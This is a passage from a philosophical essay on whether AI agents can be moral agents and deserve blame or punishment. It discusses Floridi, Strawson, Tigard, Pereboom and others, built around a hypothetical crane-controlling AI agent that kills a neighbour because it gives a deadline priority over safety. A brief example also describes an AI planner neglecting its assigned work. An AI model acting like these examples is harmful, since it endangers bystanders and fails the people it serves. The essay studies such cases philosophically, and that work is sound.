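The objection becomes stronger when extended to adaptability. A hurricane stirs up cold water from below the sea's surface, which weakens the storm, so its past effects change what it does next. A meteorologist who measures the water will say that the physical laws are the same and only the conditions have changed. Someone who sees only the storm's position and wind speed might say that its rules of behaviour have changed. MENACE likewise counts as adaptable because the observer cannot see the beads.

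Floridi would answer that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose and have to justify the choice. He also thinks that most things are not agents at any level. A defender could add that MENACE, unlike a hurricane, gets better at something, in its case noughts and crosses. That is a real difference, but "better" implies a goal, and Floridi deliberately left goals out of the theory.

### The designer's point of view

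Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, compare what a user can observe with what a designer can observe. They imagine a table that controls an artificial agent's behaviour. If the agent cannot modify the table, the designer can see that it differs from a human being. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, they think the designer still has a strong moral responsibility.

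Floridi can accept the point about responsibility, because he also says that engineers remain responsible for what they design. He disputes that the designer's view settles whether a machine is a moral agent. He argues that if a machine were disqualified because someone could trace its behaviour to its designer, neuroscience might one day disqualify people too. But neuroscience would trace people's behaviour to causes in the brain rather than to another person's decisions, so the cases may differ.

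By Floridi's criteria, the AI agent that controls the crane is a moral agent at the foreman's level but not at the developer's. A foreman who watches it catch its load on a cable, and then avoid cables for the rest of the morning, will say that it has learned. Its developer knows that the model itself has not changed.

Floridi denies that this makes the matter subjective, because describing water by its chemical composition is also a choice of level, and water is still really H₂O. But water remains H₂O when someone examines it more closely, whereas MENACE stops being an agent when someone opens the boxes. The neighbour's family would reasonably expect that whether the crane agent wronged him should not depend on who could read the code.

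### Whether the concept needs revising

Semler calls the theory "revisionist" because it changes the definition of moral agency so that machines can meet it. Semler does not object to every revision, but thinks revisionists have to explain why the concept needs one, and that they often fail to.

Large teams write software, often using components of uncertain origin. Other people modify it for years, and programs interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Floridi therefore thinks it is a mistake to insist that some person must always be the source of the harm. If people accept that a machine can be the source, they can stop searching for a culprit who may not exist and start correcting the machine.

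These are good reasons to study machines as sources of harm, but they do not show that machines are moral agents. Engineers already investigate faulty brakes and collapsed bridges without deciding that anyone is guilty or thinking that the bridge did wrong. The revision would be easier to justify if learning systems resembled people in some morally important way. Floridi and Sanders set aside the most obvious candidates, such as understanding and feeling, to avoid having to settle whether machines have minds.

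### Moor's four kinds and Brey's moral factors

The philosopher James Moor avoids a single threshold by distinguishing four kinds of ethical agent, which Véliz and Semler both summarise.

| Kind | What it is |
|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Something whose behaviour has ethical consequences |
| Implicit ethical agent | Something whose designers built ethical considerations into it, such as a cash machine |
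| Explicit ethical agent | Something that can identify ethical problems and work out what to do |
| Full ethical agent | An explicit ethical agent that also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as humans do |

Moor's categories do not match Floridi and Sanders's criteria. A cash machine that never learns is an implicit ethical agent for Moor, but not an agent for Floridi and Sanders. An email filter that learns its user's preferences can be a moral agent for them even if nobody gave it ethical rules, but Moor would place it in his lowest category. Read literally, that category could also include a gale, because a gale has ethical consequences.

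Semler thinks only the full ethical agent is a moral agent in the philosophical sense. Véliz argues that explicit and full ethical agents are the same kind, because only something that can feel could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If she is wrong, an explicit ethical agent that was not a full one would be a more plausible example of moral agency without responsibility than MENACE, since it would at least take moral considerations into account.

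Brey (2014) proposes to describe the moral importance of machines without calling them agents. He studies networks of people and things, and calls any part with moral implications a "moral factor". In the crane case, the moral factors could include the agent, its camera and the instruction to finish by noon, because changing any of them might have saved the neighbour. Brey allows that future robots may be capable of moral deliberation and so resemble human moral agents, but thinks they will probably still lack important features of human agents.

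Floridi and Sanders could object that "moral factor" puts a learning machine in the same class as a camera. The difference matters in practice. An inspector who tests a camera once has a fair idea of how it will behave next month, but a learning machine may behave differently by then, so someone has to keep checking it. Brey can accept this and say that some moral factors need closer supervision than others.

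## The view that responsibility depends on practices of blame

Some philosophers think that to be morally responsible is to be open to responses such as resentment, demands for an explanation, and forgiveness. The neighbour's family resents the man on the roof, demands to know why he did it, and may one day forgive him. An inspector who keeps checking a learning machine, by contrast, is managing a source of harm. People can address the killer and expect an answer, but they can only predict a storm and shelter from it.

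### Resentment and the objective attitude

The best-known source of this view is Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy in which he tried to reconcile two camps in the debate about free will. The "optimists" thought that blame and punishment are justified because they regulate behaviour usefully. The "pessimists" thought that wrongdoers must also deserve them, and that nobody could deserve them if earlier causes determined every act. Strawson believed that both camps had neglected the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly.

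If someone steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you wouldn't resent the accident. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they respond to another person's good will, ill will or indifference. People also feel indignation on behalf of others and guilt about their own conduct. All these feelings rest on a demand that people show one another reasonable regard. People make this demand of the man on the roof, who ignored it, but not of a gale.

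Strawson describes two kinds of reason for giving up resentment, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "she didn't know" or "he was pushed", shows that the injury did not express ill will. The woman who infected her grandfather has an excuse, but her family still expects her to care about him and would resent it if she did not. An exemption applies to the person, not just the injury. If someone is a small child, lives in a world of delusions or has no moral sense at all, other people stop making the usual demand for good will, or make it only in part.

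They then tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. They can fight or negotiate with the person, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

People sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults, for instance to get relief from a difficult relationship. Parents combine the two attitudes when they scold a young child. The scolding is partly training and partly a rehearsal of blame, and it gradually becomes real blame as the child grows up.

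### An agent that apologises and does it again

Suppose the site manager asks the crane agent why it killed the neighbour. It says it gave too much weight to the noon deadline, should have stopped when the camera showed a man on the pavement, and is deeply sorry. Two days later, on another roof, it kills a second person in the same way and apologises in almost the same words.

According to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that others could properly resent the attitude behind the act, and gives up that attitude for the future. If a human crane driver apologised and then did the same thing again, people would conclude either that the apology was insincere, and resent him more, or that he could not control himself, and resent him less. The agent fits neither description well. Its apology may have identified the mistake correctly, but unless someone saved its notes, it began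 the second job with no record of having apologised, so its promise to do better could not guide what it did.

The manager will probably feel frustrated. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about Strawson's lecture, counts frustration and disappointment as objective attitudes, because they do not respond to the quality of anyone's will. These attitudes fit an agent whose apologies change nothing, and they should lead the manager to look for a fault in its training.

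Still, a purely objective attitude leaves out the fact that people can give the agent reasons. If the manager tells it that schoolchildren use the pavement at noon, it may postpone the work until one o'clock. Nobody can do this with a storm or a giraffe. If the agent also kept a record of its mistakes, and its apologies reliably predicted better conduct, people would have grounds for treating it somewhat as parents treat a child. But resentment would fit only if the agent's acts expressed disregard for people. Strawson's account explains why such disregard matters, but it cannot establish whether a machine has a will that could be good or bad.

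### Whether feeling resentment is enough

One could try to avoid the question by saying that a machine becomes responsible as soon as people resent it. Cross (2015), in *Can Morality Be Computed*, a master's thesis, argues roughly as follows:

1. Moral agency is something that develops, since people hold adults responsible but not infants.
2. AI systems may develop to a point where people feel gratitude or resentment towards what they do.
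3. People who feel this way can be said to regard the systems as morally responsible, and so as moral agents.

Cross thinks there would then be little use in asking whether people ought to feel this way, because they could not feel otherwise. But regarding something as responsible does not make it so. Someone may resent the man who stepped on her hand until she learns that another person pushed him. Her resentment was real but mistaken, and Strawson's account of excuses depends on the possibility of such mistakes. People also swear at printers, but once they calm down they do not believe the printer wronged them.

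Strawson says that the reactive attitudes as a whole need no outside justification, because they come with human society. He compares them to the habit of learning from past experience, which people could not give up even if philosophers failed to justify it. This may reassure people who already blame one another, but it gives no reason to start blaming a new kind of thing. Strawson also thinks the practice leaves endless room for internal criticism and change, so people can still argue about whether machines belong in it.

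Three claims about machines are easy to confuse. The first is that people should assign responsibility according to how a machine appears to them. The second is that some parts of responsibility apply to machines and others do not. The third is that people have some reason to blame machines whether or not machines deserve it.

### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, starts from the fact that nobody can look into another mind. People hold their colleagues responsible without first proving that the colleagues are conscious or free. Even a court that wants to know what a defendant was thinking must rely on words, behaviour and an imagined reconstruction of the crime. Coeckelbergh leaves open what a robot is really like, but concludes that people would be justified in giving it "virtual" responsibility to the extent that it appeared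 to have the capacities they expect of a moral agent.

Virtual responsibility requires only virtual blame and punishment, so it would be enough for a robot to look unhappy when people scolded it. Coeckelbergh is wary of this "theatre of punishment". It might satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he suspects that it would make society less humane. In 2009 he thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, and that people should therefore blame users and designers. An AI agent that discusses its reasons and expresses remorse comes much closer to appearing to be a moral agent than the robots of that time did.

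The main difficulty with Coeckelbergh's test is that it relies on how an agent appears. Suppose two cranes run the same software and each kills a person in the same way, but one company has told its agent to apologise warmly and the other has told its agent to report only technical data. The first agent will appear more like a moral agent, and on Coeckelbergh's view it may have more virtual responsibility, even though the two differ only by a one-sentence instruction. Training makes the problem worse, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce the words of a remorseful person whether or not anything in it resembles remorse.

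Coeckelbergh could answer that there are better and worse ways of judging appearances, and that a careful observer would notice the added instruction. But although people have only appearances to go on, the observer would then be using them as evidence about how the agent works. Courts do the same. If a brain scan shows that the man on the roof had a seizure, the court changes its verdict even though the film of his arm looks the same.

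### Which parts of responsibility a machine could have

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, also wants to show how people might hold machines responsible, but relies less on how machines look and more on human attitudes and dealings within the moral community. He draws on recent theories that divide responsibility into parts. One of these, by the philosopher David Shoemaker, distinguishes three:

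- Attributability: an act belongs to someone in a way that reflects on them, as a cruel remark reflects on a cruel person.
- Answerability: someone owes others the reasons for a decision.
- Accountability: someone is open to blame or censure for what they did.

The crane agent might have some of these kinds of responsibility and not others. Its priorities are attributable to it in a thin sense, since it regularly puts deadlines before people, but it is harder to say whether they amount to a character. It can give reasons when asked, and Tigard has suggested that engineers should design systems that can explain their behaviour to users. The reasons would have to be the ones that actually produced the behaviour, which a fluent explanation does not guarantee. Accountability is the hardest kind to extend to machines. A system could learn from sanctions, but Tigard admits that this falls short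 of the responsibility people ascribe to one another. In a follow-up article, Tigard places moral responsibility primarily in the natural moral community, even if that community now contains artificial agents.

This claim is more modest than Coeckelbergh's and easier to defend. It also shows why people can agree about everything a machine does but disagree about whether it is "responsible". Someone who asks the machine to explain itself treats it as answerable, but need not think that it deserves to suffer or should feel ashamed.

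### Six things that blame does

Gogoshin, in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, proposes asking what is good about blame and praise, regardless of whether machines could be responsible. Altehenger and Menges address that question for blame, arguing that if blaming a certain kind of thing would still do enough of what makes blame valuable, people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame things of that kind, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. They restrict the argument to AI systems with goals and some representation of the world. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

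The table lists six functions of blame and the verdicts of Altehenger and Menges on AI systems. The last column applies the same functions to the gale.

| What blame does | AI system | Gale |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the guilty suffer | No: blame probably cannot hurt it | No |
| Changes the wrongdoer's conduct | Yes, if it can learn from blame | No |
| Starts a conversation about the wrong | Yes, at least among people | No: there was no wrong to discuss |
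| Protests against how someone was treated | Yes: its priorities were unacceptable | No: it has no priorities |
| Signals the blamer's values and solidarity | Yes | Only sympathy for the victim |
| Adjusts a relationship after a breach | Yes: people stop relying on it | No: it had no standard to meet |

Altehenger and Menges do not regret the failure in the first row, because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself. On conversation and protest, they point out that people still discuss and condemn the crimes of long-dead slaveholders and Nazis. These wrongdoers cannot explain themselves or reform, but condemning them helps the living think about right and wrong and stand up for victims. A pedestrian who condemns the car's priorities can do the same, even if the car understands nothing.

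One weakness of the comparison with the dead is that people condemn slaveholders because they were moral agents when they acted, and death does not change that. If a supposed slaveholder turned out to be a character in a novel, people could still use the story to discuss slavery, but they would stop blaming him. The pedestrian could also protest just as strongly against whoever set the car's priorities.

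Altehenger and Menges illustrate how blame adjusts relationships by imagining an AI system that draws up staff plans for a large house. It works well for a long time, then starts to neglect the plans and search the internet for bargains instead. Its users stop trusting it and order a replacement, as an employer might take the task away from a careless butler. Altehenger and Menges accept that people can also blame pets in this sense. But if blame includes no longer wanting to play with a cat that scratches, a machine can be open to blame without being much like the man on the roof.

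### Punishment and retraining

Optimists justify blame on the ground that it improves conduct. This explains the usual excuses quite well, because punishing someone for a seizure will not prevent the next one. It also explains why nobody punishes storms, since punishment cannot change what a storm does. On this view, a machine that changed its conduct in response to blame could appropriately be blamed, as the killer can.

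Altehenger and Menges describe two ways this could happen. The system could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would change its priorities if the complaints were fair. Or it could learn to recognise blame from a large collection of examples and then update itself. They note that such a system might respond better than people do, since people often know what they should do and fail to do it, or answer criticism by accusing someone else.

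But developers can change a machine without blaming it. To stop the crane agent from swinging loads over pedestrians, they could retrain it on many similar tasks, scoring it highly when it waits for people to pass and poorly when it does not. This can work even if the agent does not know that it killed anyone and does not dislike low scores. A prison sentence deters the man on the roof through his own reasoning, because he knows what will happen if he kills again and does not want it to. Retraining is more like an operation that removes the inclination to kill.

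The difference between retraining and punishment is clearer when a model has many copies. If the same model controls a thousand cranes and one of them kills someone, retraining changes all of them, including the 999 that have killed nobody. People would not normally think this unjust to the 999, but imprisoning 999 innocent crane drivers for what one had done would be grossly unjust. A threat of deletion in the agent's instructions would be more like deterrence, since the agent could take it into account before acting. Even then, a plain instruction to keep away from pedestrians might work just as well.

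### Whether something that cannot suffer can be punished

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly offered to surrender. He argues that people could not punish the aircraft unless it could suffer. Frustrating its goals by confining or destroying it would not be enough. Its suffering would have to matter so much that people who punished it and then discovered it was innocent would feel they had committed a serious wrong. Himma applies his point about pride and shame to both blame and punishment.

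The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the opposite view. It supposes that future military robots will need "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that the robot did wrong and how seriously, and then changes how the robot evaluates similar acts. The state need not feel like anything. If a robot with this capacity bombed the soldiers because an earlier surrender had been a trick, it could be condemned, acknowledge the fault and act differently next time. The essay concludes that such a robot would deserve blame within the kind of work it was trained for.

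The essay concedes that, strictly speaking, punishment must harm someone. It therefore uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could restore trust, teach other robots and people what not to do, and show the enemy that their lives count. The essay suggests that one reason to accept harming human offenders may be that the pain of guilt helps them improve. On this view, it is better if a robot can improve without pain, and people who still want it to suffer should ask whether that wish is a good reason to punish humans either.

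This is a strong reply to the claim that punishing a robot would be pointless, but Sparrow's test still marks an important difference. If engineers disabled the wrong robot, they would have wasted equipment and taught a false lesson, but they would not have done the robot an injustice if the essay is right that such robots would not be moral patients. Strawson's account of punishment supports Sparrow. It says that people who punish partly withdraw their usual goodwill, including their wish that others be spared suffering, while still regarding the offender as a member of the moral community. If a robot cannot suffer, people have no such wish to withdraw.

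Companies are a harder case for Sparrow. Tigard notes that the law fines them even though they are unlikely to respond to punishment as people do. A fine is partly meant to change what the company does, and it can do this even if no one suffers much, including the shareholders who arguably bear the loss. Deterrence requires only that the target prefers to avoid the penalty and can act on that preference. So something that cannot feel could be punished if punishment means deterrence, but not if it means making an offender suffer as much as he deserves.

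The essay's last question is why engineers should not design the robot to correct itself as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. This question may damage the essay's argument more than Sparrow's objection does. The essay accepts that engineers might do this, and that nobody would then need to punish the robot, though the robot could still deserve punishment.

### Whether useful blame is deserved

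The main objection to the forward-looking case is that blame can be useful without being deserved. If the police framed an innocent man for pushing the chimney pot, convicting him might deter others as effectively as convicting the killer. Strawson makes the related complaint against the optimists that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right *sort* of basis" for the practice as people understand it. The neighbour's family does not resent the killer in order to improve him. Tigard acknowledges that theories based on consequences may fail to explain attitudes like this resentment and to distinguish wrongdoers properly from others.

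The forward-looking case also gives a strange result for very capable machines. Tigard observes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed human intelligence. If responsibility depended on whether penalties work, a machine too intelligent to be deterred would be no more responsible than the storm, even if it understood exactly what it was doing.

Altehenger and Menges avoid part of the objection by separating whether it makes sense to blame a machine from whether the machine is blameworthy. They agree that blame is fully appropriate only if its target deserves it. But they argue that blaming the innocent is wrong mainly because it hurts them, and that blame probably does not hurt an AI system. They accept that blaming a machine may let a guilty designer or company escape attention, which could outweigh the reasons for blaming it. Sometimes, though, no one else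 is to blame, or the victim needs support at once and the real culprit is not there.

This answers the complaint that blaming machines would be unfair to them, but undeserved blame is usually mistaken as well as harmful. Someone who blames a dead man for a murder he did not commit is wrong about him, even though the blame cannot hurt him. Similarly, blaming the crane agent might comfort the neighbour's family and do the agent no harm, but that would not mean the agent deserved it.

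Defenders of the forward-looking case can apply it to the practice of blame as a whole rather than to each act of blame. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson himself as a consequentialist of some kind, and parts of the lecture fit that reading. Strawson says that if people could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, they could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. A practice adopted on this basis could still forbid blaming the innocent, because nobody would trust it otherwise.

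Strawson thought that people cannot choose whether to have a practice of blaming one another. They have more choice about machines, since they decide what to build, how it talks and whether it apologises. They could reasonably decide to include some machines in the practice of blame if that made the machines safer and did not protect the companies behind them. But if the practice kept its rule against blaming the innocent, they would still have to find out whether a particular machine was guilty, and the usefulness of blaming it would not be evidence that it was.

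## Whether an agent that was caused or designed to act can be to blame

Someone could defend the crane agent against blame for the neighbour's death by arguing that developers trained it to put deadlines first and that it did not choose its training. Someone could similarly defend the man on the roof by arguing that he did not choose his genes, his parents or the town he grew up in, and that these made him someone who would push a chimney pot onto his neighbour. Most people take the first defence more seriously than the second, but free-will sceptics think both succeed.

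According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, sceptics about moral responsibility agree that nothing justifies blame in the "basic desert" sense. Someone deserves blame in this sense simply for what they did, whether or not blaming them does any good. Spinoza, Schopenhauer and Nietzsche defended versions of this scepticism, and its recent defenders include Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso.

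Much of the dispute concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Incompatibilists think nobody could be responsible if determinism were true, while compatibilists think people still could be. Keshet's definition of free will as authorship is compatibilist, although he denies that language models have free will.

### Prisons for hurricanes

The neuroscientist Sam Harris writes in *Free Will* (2012) that if people could "incarcerate earthquakes and hurricanes for their crimes", they would build prisons for them too. People already fight epidemics and dangerous animals without attributing free will to them, and Harris thinks they could deal with dangerous criminals in the same way. Courts would still have to establish who committed a crime and how likely that person was to commit another. But punishment would have no point unless it deterred or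 reformed people. In an earlier version of the passage, which *Clark on Sam Harris and free will* (2010) quotes, Harris says that condemned prisoners were unlucky in their genes and upbringing, among other things, and asks which of these they were responsible for.

The sentence about hurricanes mentions crimes and prisons but not killers. Harris compares killers with hurricanes more directly in *There is No Free Will*, from the radio programme *To the Best of Our Knowledge*. He says that when a hurricane or a grizzly bear kills people, nobody expects it to have done otherwise, and that people should learn to see "moral monsters" in the same way.

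The comparison depends on the two purposes a prison can serve. It keeps dangerous people away from others, and many people think it also gives the guilty what they deserve. A prison that could hold a hurricane would be worth building for safety, and nobody would care whether the hurricane deserved it. Harris wants people to think about human prisoners the same way. He need not claim that killers resemble hurricanes in every way, and he accepts that people plan, reason and respond to incentives.

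Dennett reviewed the book in January 2014, and a journal later published the review as *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017). He agrees that nobody is the ultimate source of their own character, since people would have to create themselves first. But he thinks responsibility requires only certain abilities, which can exist in a deterministic world. A car going 60 miles an hour can also go 80, although it never will while the driver's foot stays where it is. Similarly, he thinks the way to find out whether a murderer could have held back is to look at what he does in slightly different circumstances, not to ask what he would have done with every atom in the same place. A bridge player who thoughtlessly plays an ace could have played a six, unlike a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card. Dennett adds that adults are partly responsible for their characters, because they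 can work on their own habits.

Dennett thinks that if choices came out of nowhere, as Harris sometimes suggests, they would matter only because they can do a lot of damage, as lightning bolts can. He also worries that if punishment were abolished, a state that regarded all offenders as patients might lock them in asylums and treat them against their will for as long as it liked.

Harris replied in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014) that a killer could not have done otherwise with his brain exactly as it was, so it is irrational to hate him. Nobody demands better behaviour from sharks or mosquitoes. Harris thinks it makes sense to demand it from people who can respond, but only because the demand affects what they and others do next. He compares Dennett's defence of free will to saying that Atlantis is real because it is actually Sicily, which exists but isn't the sunken civilisation that people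 believed in.

The two disagree less than their tone suggests. Both would lock up the killer and would treat someone who can respond to reasons differently from someone who cannot. Dennett defends punishment mostly by its benefits, comparing it to red and yellow cards in football, so he does little to show that a killer deserves to suffer regardless of the consequences. He does more to show that a killer has abilities a hurricane lacks, and that these abilities, whatever caused them, should affect how people treat him.

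However, one part of the reply may not help a machine. The cover of Harris's book shows the strings of a puppet, and Dennett objects that the environment is not a puppeteer. A ripe apple doesn't control the person who sees it and picks it, but other people can have plans for her and threaten her freedom by secretly influencing what she believes. Harris answers that he never meant to compare ordinary causes to a human puppeteer. But an AI agent has people behind it who wanted it to behave in certain ways, so anyone who argues that it can be responsible has to explain why that kind of influence doesn't rule out responsibility.

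### Restraint without blame

Even if nobody deserves blame, people need protection from killers. Pereboom proposed in 2001 that the state should treat dangerous offenders like carriers of a contagious disease. Suppose the woman who infected her grandfather had Ebola. The authorities could isolate her without thinking that she had done anything wrong, because she would endanger others. On this "quarantine model", the state may detain a murderer for the same reason. It should not isolate the woman for longer, or in worse conditions, than safety requires, and it should try to cure her. Likewise, it should release murderers who are no longer dangerous and help the others to change.

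Caruso has developed this into a "public health-quarantine model". Public health officials isolate people who are already ill, but they also try to prevent illness by dealing with its social causes. Caruso wants governments to do the same with the social causes of crime.

The authorities may isolate a carrier of a disease before she has infected anyone, so the comparison with disease seems to allow the state to detain a man who has not hurt anyone because it expects him to kill someone. Caruso discusses a version of this worry from the philosopher McCormick, who points out that doctors often diagnose psychopathy at a very young age. Detaining everyone with the diagnosis would conflict with the humane spirit of the model. McCormick also asks whether the model would permit forced therapy. Caruso's defenders could answer that predictions of violence are much less reliable than tests for a virus,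 but this answer would weaken if the predictions improved. Other critics point out that detention does serious harm even when nobody calls it punishment. They think people who reject punishment because its justification is uncertain should hold detention to the same standard.

These objections are much weaker when the dangerous thing is a machine. If the crane agent cannot feel and is not a moral patient, its owner can switch it off on suspicion alone without wronging it. Engineers can also keep it away from building sites until they have tested it. People can do neither with a gale and can only take shelter. The quarantine model is therefore a sensible policy when nobody is sure whether a machine deserves blame. But the policy would work equally well if some machines did deserve blame, so its success would not be evidence that the sceptic is right.

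### Four versions of a murder

Pereboom's best-known argument for scepticism uses four stories in which Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons. As Buckareff explains in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Plum always meets four conditions that compatibilists have proposed as enough for free action. His act flows from his character without anyone forcing him. He wants to act on the desire that moves him. His thinking is moderately reasons-responsive, and he can understand moral reasons and control himself in the light of them. The stories differ only in how Plum came to reason selfishly:

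- The button. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
- The programming. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time. They do not interfere again.
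- The upbringing. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in the same way.
- Ordinary causes. Plum is a normal person in a deterministic world, and nobody set out to make him selfish.

The argument then has three steps:

1. Plum is not responsible in the button case.
2. No difference between one case and the next can explain why he would be responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one.
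3. So Plum is not responsible in the case with ordinary causes either.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. If determinism is true, the same applies to the man on the roof.

Pereboom argues that Plum would still not be responsible if the thing that manipulated him were a machine that had come into existence by chance, with no designer. This answers the objection that Plum seems innocent only because the scientists are using him. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a very kind person. While she sleeps, a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values. The next day she thinks it over, decides to kill her neighbour and does so. If Natalie is not to blame, it cannot be because somebody manipulated her.

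Chance does not seem to make a manipulated person responsible either. De Marco and Cyr also describe Paru, whose values have changed in much the same way. Determinism is false in her world, and until the last moment she might kill Peter, kill his twin Pecker, or faint. She kills Peter, but many people would still excuse her. This is a problem for incompatibilists who believe in free will, since they usually say that a choice is free only if the past leaves it open. The case is another reason to doubt that a random draw could make an AI agent responsible for what it does.

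### Finding a difference or accepting the result

People who give what the philosopher Michael McKenna calls a "soft-line" reply argue that there is a relevant difference between the manipulated person and an ordinary one. Those who give what he calls a "hard-line" reply accept that there is no such difference, but argue that the manipulated person is responsible too.

Buckareff gives a soft-line reply to the button case, arguing that Plum does not even act intentionally. He relies on the idea that an act is intentional only if an intention causes it in the right way. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to get rid of the man on his rope, and the thought makes him so nervous that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. The causation can also go wrong when it passes through another person's decisions. If a scientist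 reads someone's intentions and chooses to move his body to match them, the movements are up to the scientist. Buckareff thinks the button gives Plum's manipulators similar power over his decision, and that ordinary causes give no one such power.

This may explain why Plum seems innocent in the button case, but it does not cover the programming case, where nobody interferes while he is deciding. Similar objections in Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* led Pereboom to modify his argument in 2014. But a sceptic can usually respond to a soft-line reply by inventing another case. In one of Mele's examples, the goddess Diana knows all the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe. She creates a fertilised egg that will become a man called Ernie, because she knows that thirty years later he will perform a particular act. She never interferes with his mind. A compatibilist could still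 say that Ernie, unlike ordinary people, is carrying out someone's plan, but this would not distinguish Natalie from ordinary people.

McKenna gives a hard-line reply by going through Pereboom's cases in the opposite order. An open-minded person who starts with the case of ordinary causes should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible, because the question at issue is whether people in a deterministic world can be responsible. If Pereboom is right that no difference between the cases matters, she should be undecided about the button case too. McKenna adds that new parents and religious converts sometimes report radical changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, but people usually still hold them responsible.

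McKenna's reply can convince someone who is less sure that the button removes Plum's responsibility than that ordinary murderers are responsible. But many people feel certain that scientists who secretly alter a man's brain take away his responsibility, and they will think McKenna should have started from that case. Some hard-liners try to make their conclusion easier to accept by saying that Plum is responsible for the murder but not for the character he acted from, or that he is less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer. Others suspect that readers are so angry with the scientists that they overlook Plum's own part in the killing.

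### Where a trained machine belongs

An AI agent most closely resembles the programmed Plum, because people made it and chose many of its tendencies. But parts of its history are more like an upbringing. Most of the people whose writing a language model learns from had no plans for it, and it absorbs their writing much as a child picks up a culture. The later training, in which its outputs are scored, is closer to what Plum's community did. Pressing the button is more like an intruder breaking into the crane's software and changing "wait" to "swing" in the agent's plan. Few people would say that the agent had then decided to kill anyone.

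The table compares the cases by two differences that soft-line replies often use. The entries for the crane agent assume that no intruder interfered.

| Killer | Source of the decision | Did someone plan the killing? | Did a change override earlier values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum with the button | A signal to his brain | Yes | Yes |
| Programmed Plum | Programming at his creation | Yes | No |
| Plum with the upbringing | Training by his community | Not necessarily | No |
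| Plum with ordinary causes | Genes and experience | No | No |
| Natalie | An electromagnetic storm | No | Yes |
| Crane agent | Training and instructions | No | No settled values to override |

The crane agent's developers wanted it to finish on time, not to kill the neighbour. If responsibility disappears only when someone carries out another person's plan to do harm, the agent has no such excuse. A weapon trained by its makers to kill a particular person would have a stronger excuse. The crane agent still differs from Plum in the case with ordinary causes, because its developers deliberately gave it its tendencies for their own ends. Whether that excuses it depends on why being designed would undermine responsibility.

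### Whether design is a kind of manipulation

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that a robot could have every capacity of a moral agent and still not be responsible for what it does, because of its history. They draw on Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her values. Mele imagines Chuck, who deliberately made himself into someone who enjoys killing, and Sally, who is exceptionally gentle. While Sally sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's. Both then kill, acting on the same values, but only Chuck seems blameworthy. Hakli and Mäkelä think that being engineered likewise deprives a robot of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

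But Sally had values of her own, and a capacity to revise them, before the psychologists bypassed that capacity. A newly made robot has no earlier values or capacity of this kind, so it is more like Ernie. De Marco and Cyr point out that views based on bypassing cannot explain how Ernie differs from an ordinary person, because Diana finished her work before there was anything to bypass. Sally is more like a robot that developed values through long experience before engineers secretly replaced them.

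Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that the obstacle to blaming a machine is its design. He distinguishes limiting a person's options from controlling how she chooses between them. Suppose a schemer secretly arranges that a woman can do only things that hurt her colleague. If she steals his savings because she wants to, she can still be responsible. But if the schemer implants the beliefs and desires that make her steal, she is not free, even though she does what she wants. Courtenage thinks that designers control machines in this second way. They build a machine to achieve their own goal, and they can rely on it only if its design controls what it aims at and how it chooses.

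Courtenage argues that this excuse does not apply to companies. A company also has founders who give it goals and rules, but its members have wills that the founders did not design. Its directors can change its policies because they themselves care about equality or the environment. Courtenage therefore agrees with List that some companies are responsible, but denies that the same follows for machines. A machine may have human users and supervisors, but they are not part of it the way members are part of a company.

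He considers two ways in which a machine might escape its design. It might choose at random, but then its designers have decided that it should follow the random result. Or it might rewrite its own code, but then it would judge its design by standards that came from that design. The second objection seems to apply to people too. A woman who rejects part of her upbringing relies on abilities and standards that her upbringing helped to give her. Dennett thinks this is how people improve themselves, and that they can take some credit for the result.

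Courtenage allows that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from happy people. He compares it to a person whose teachers have influenced her but left her enough freedom to be responsible for herself. He admits he does not know where to draw the line.

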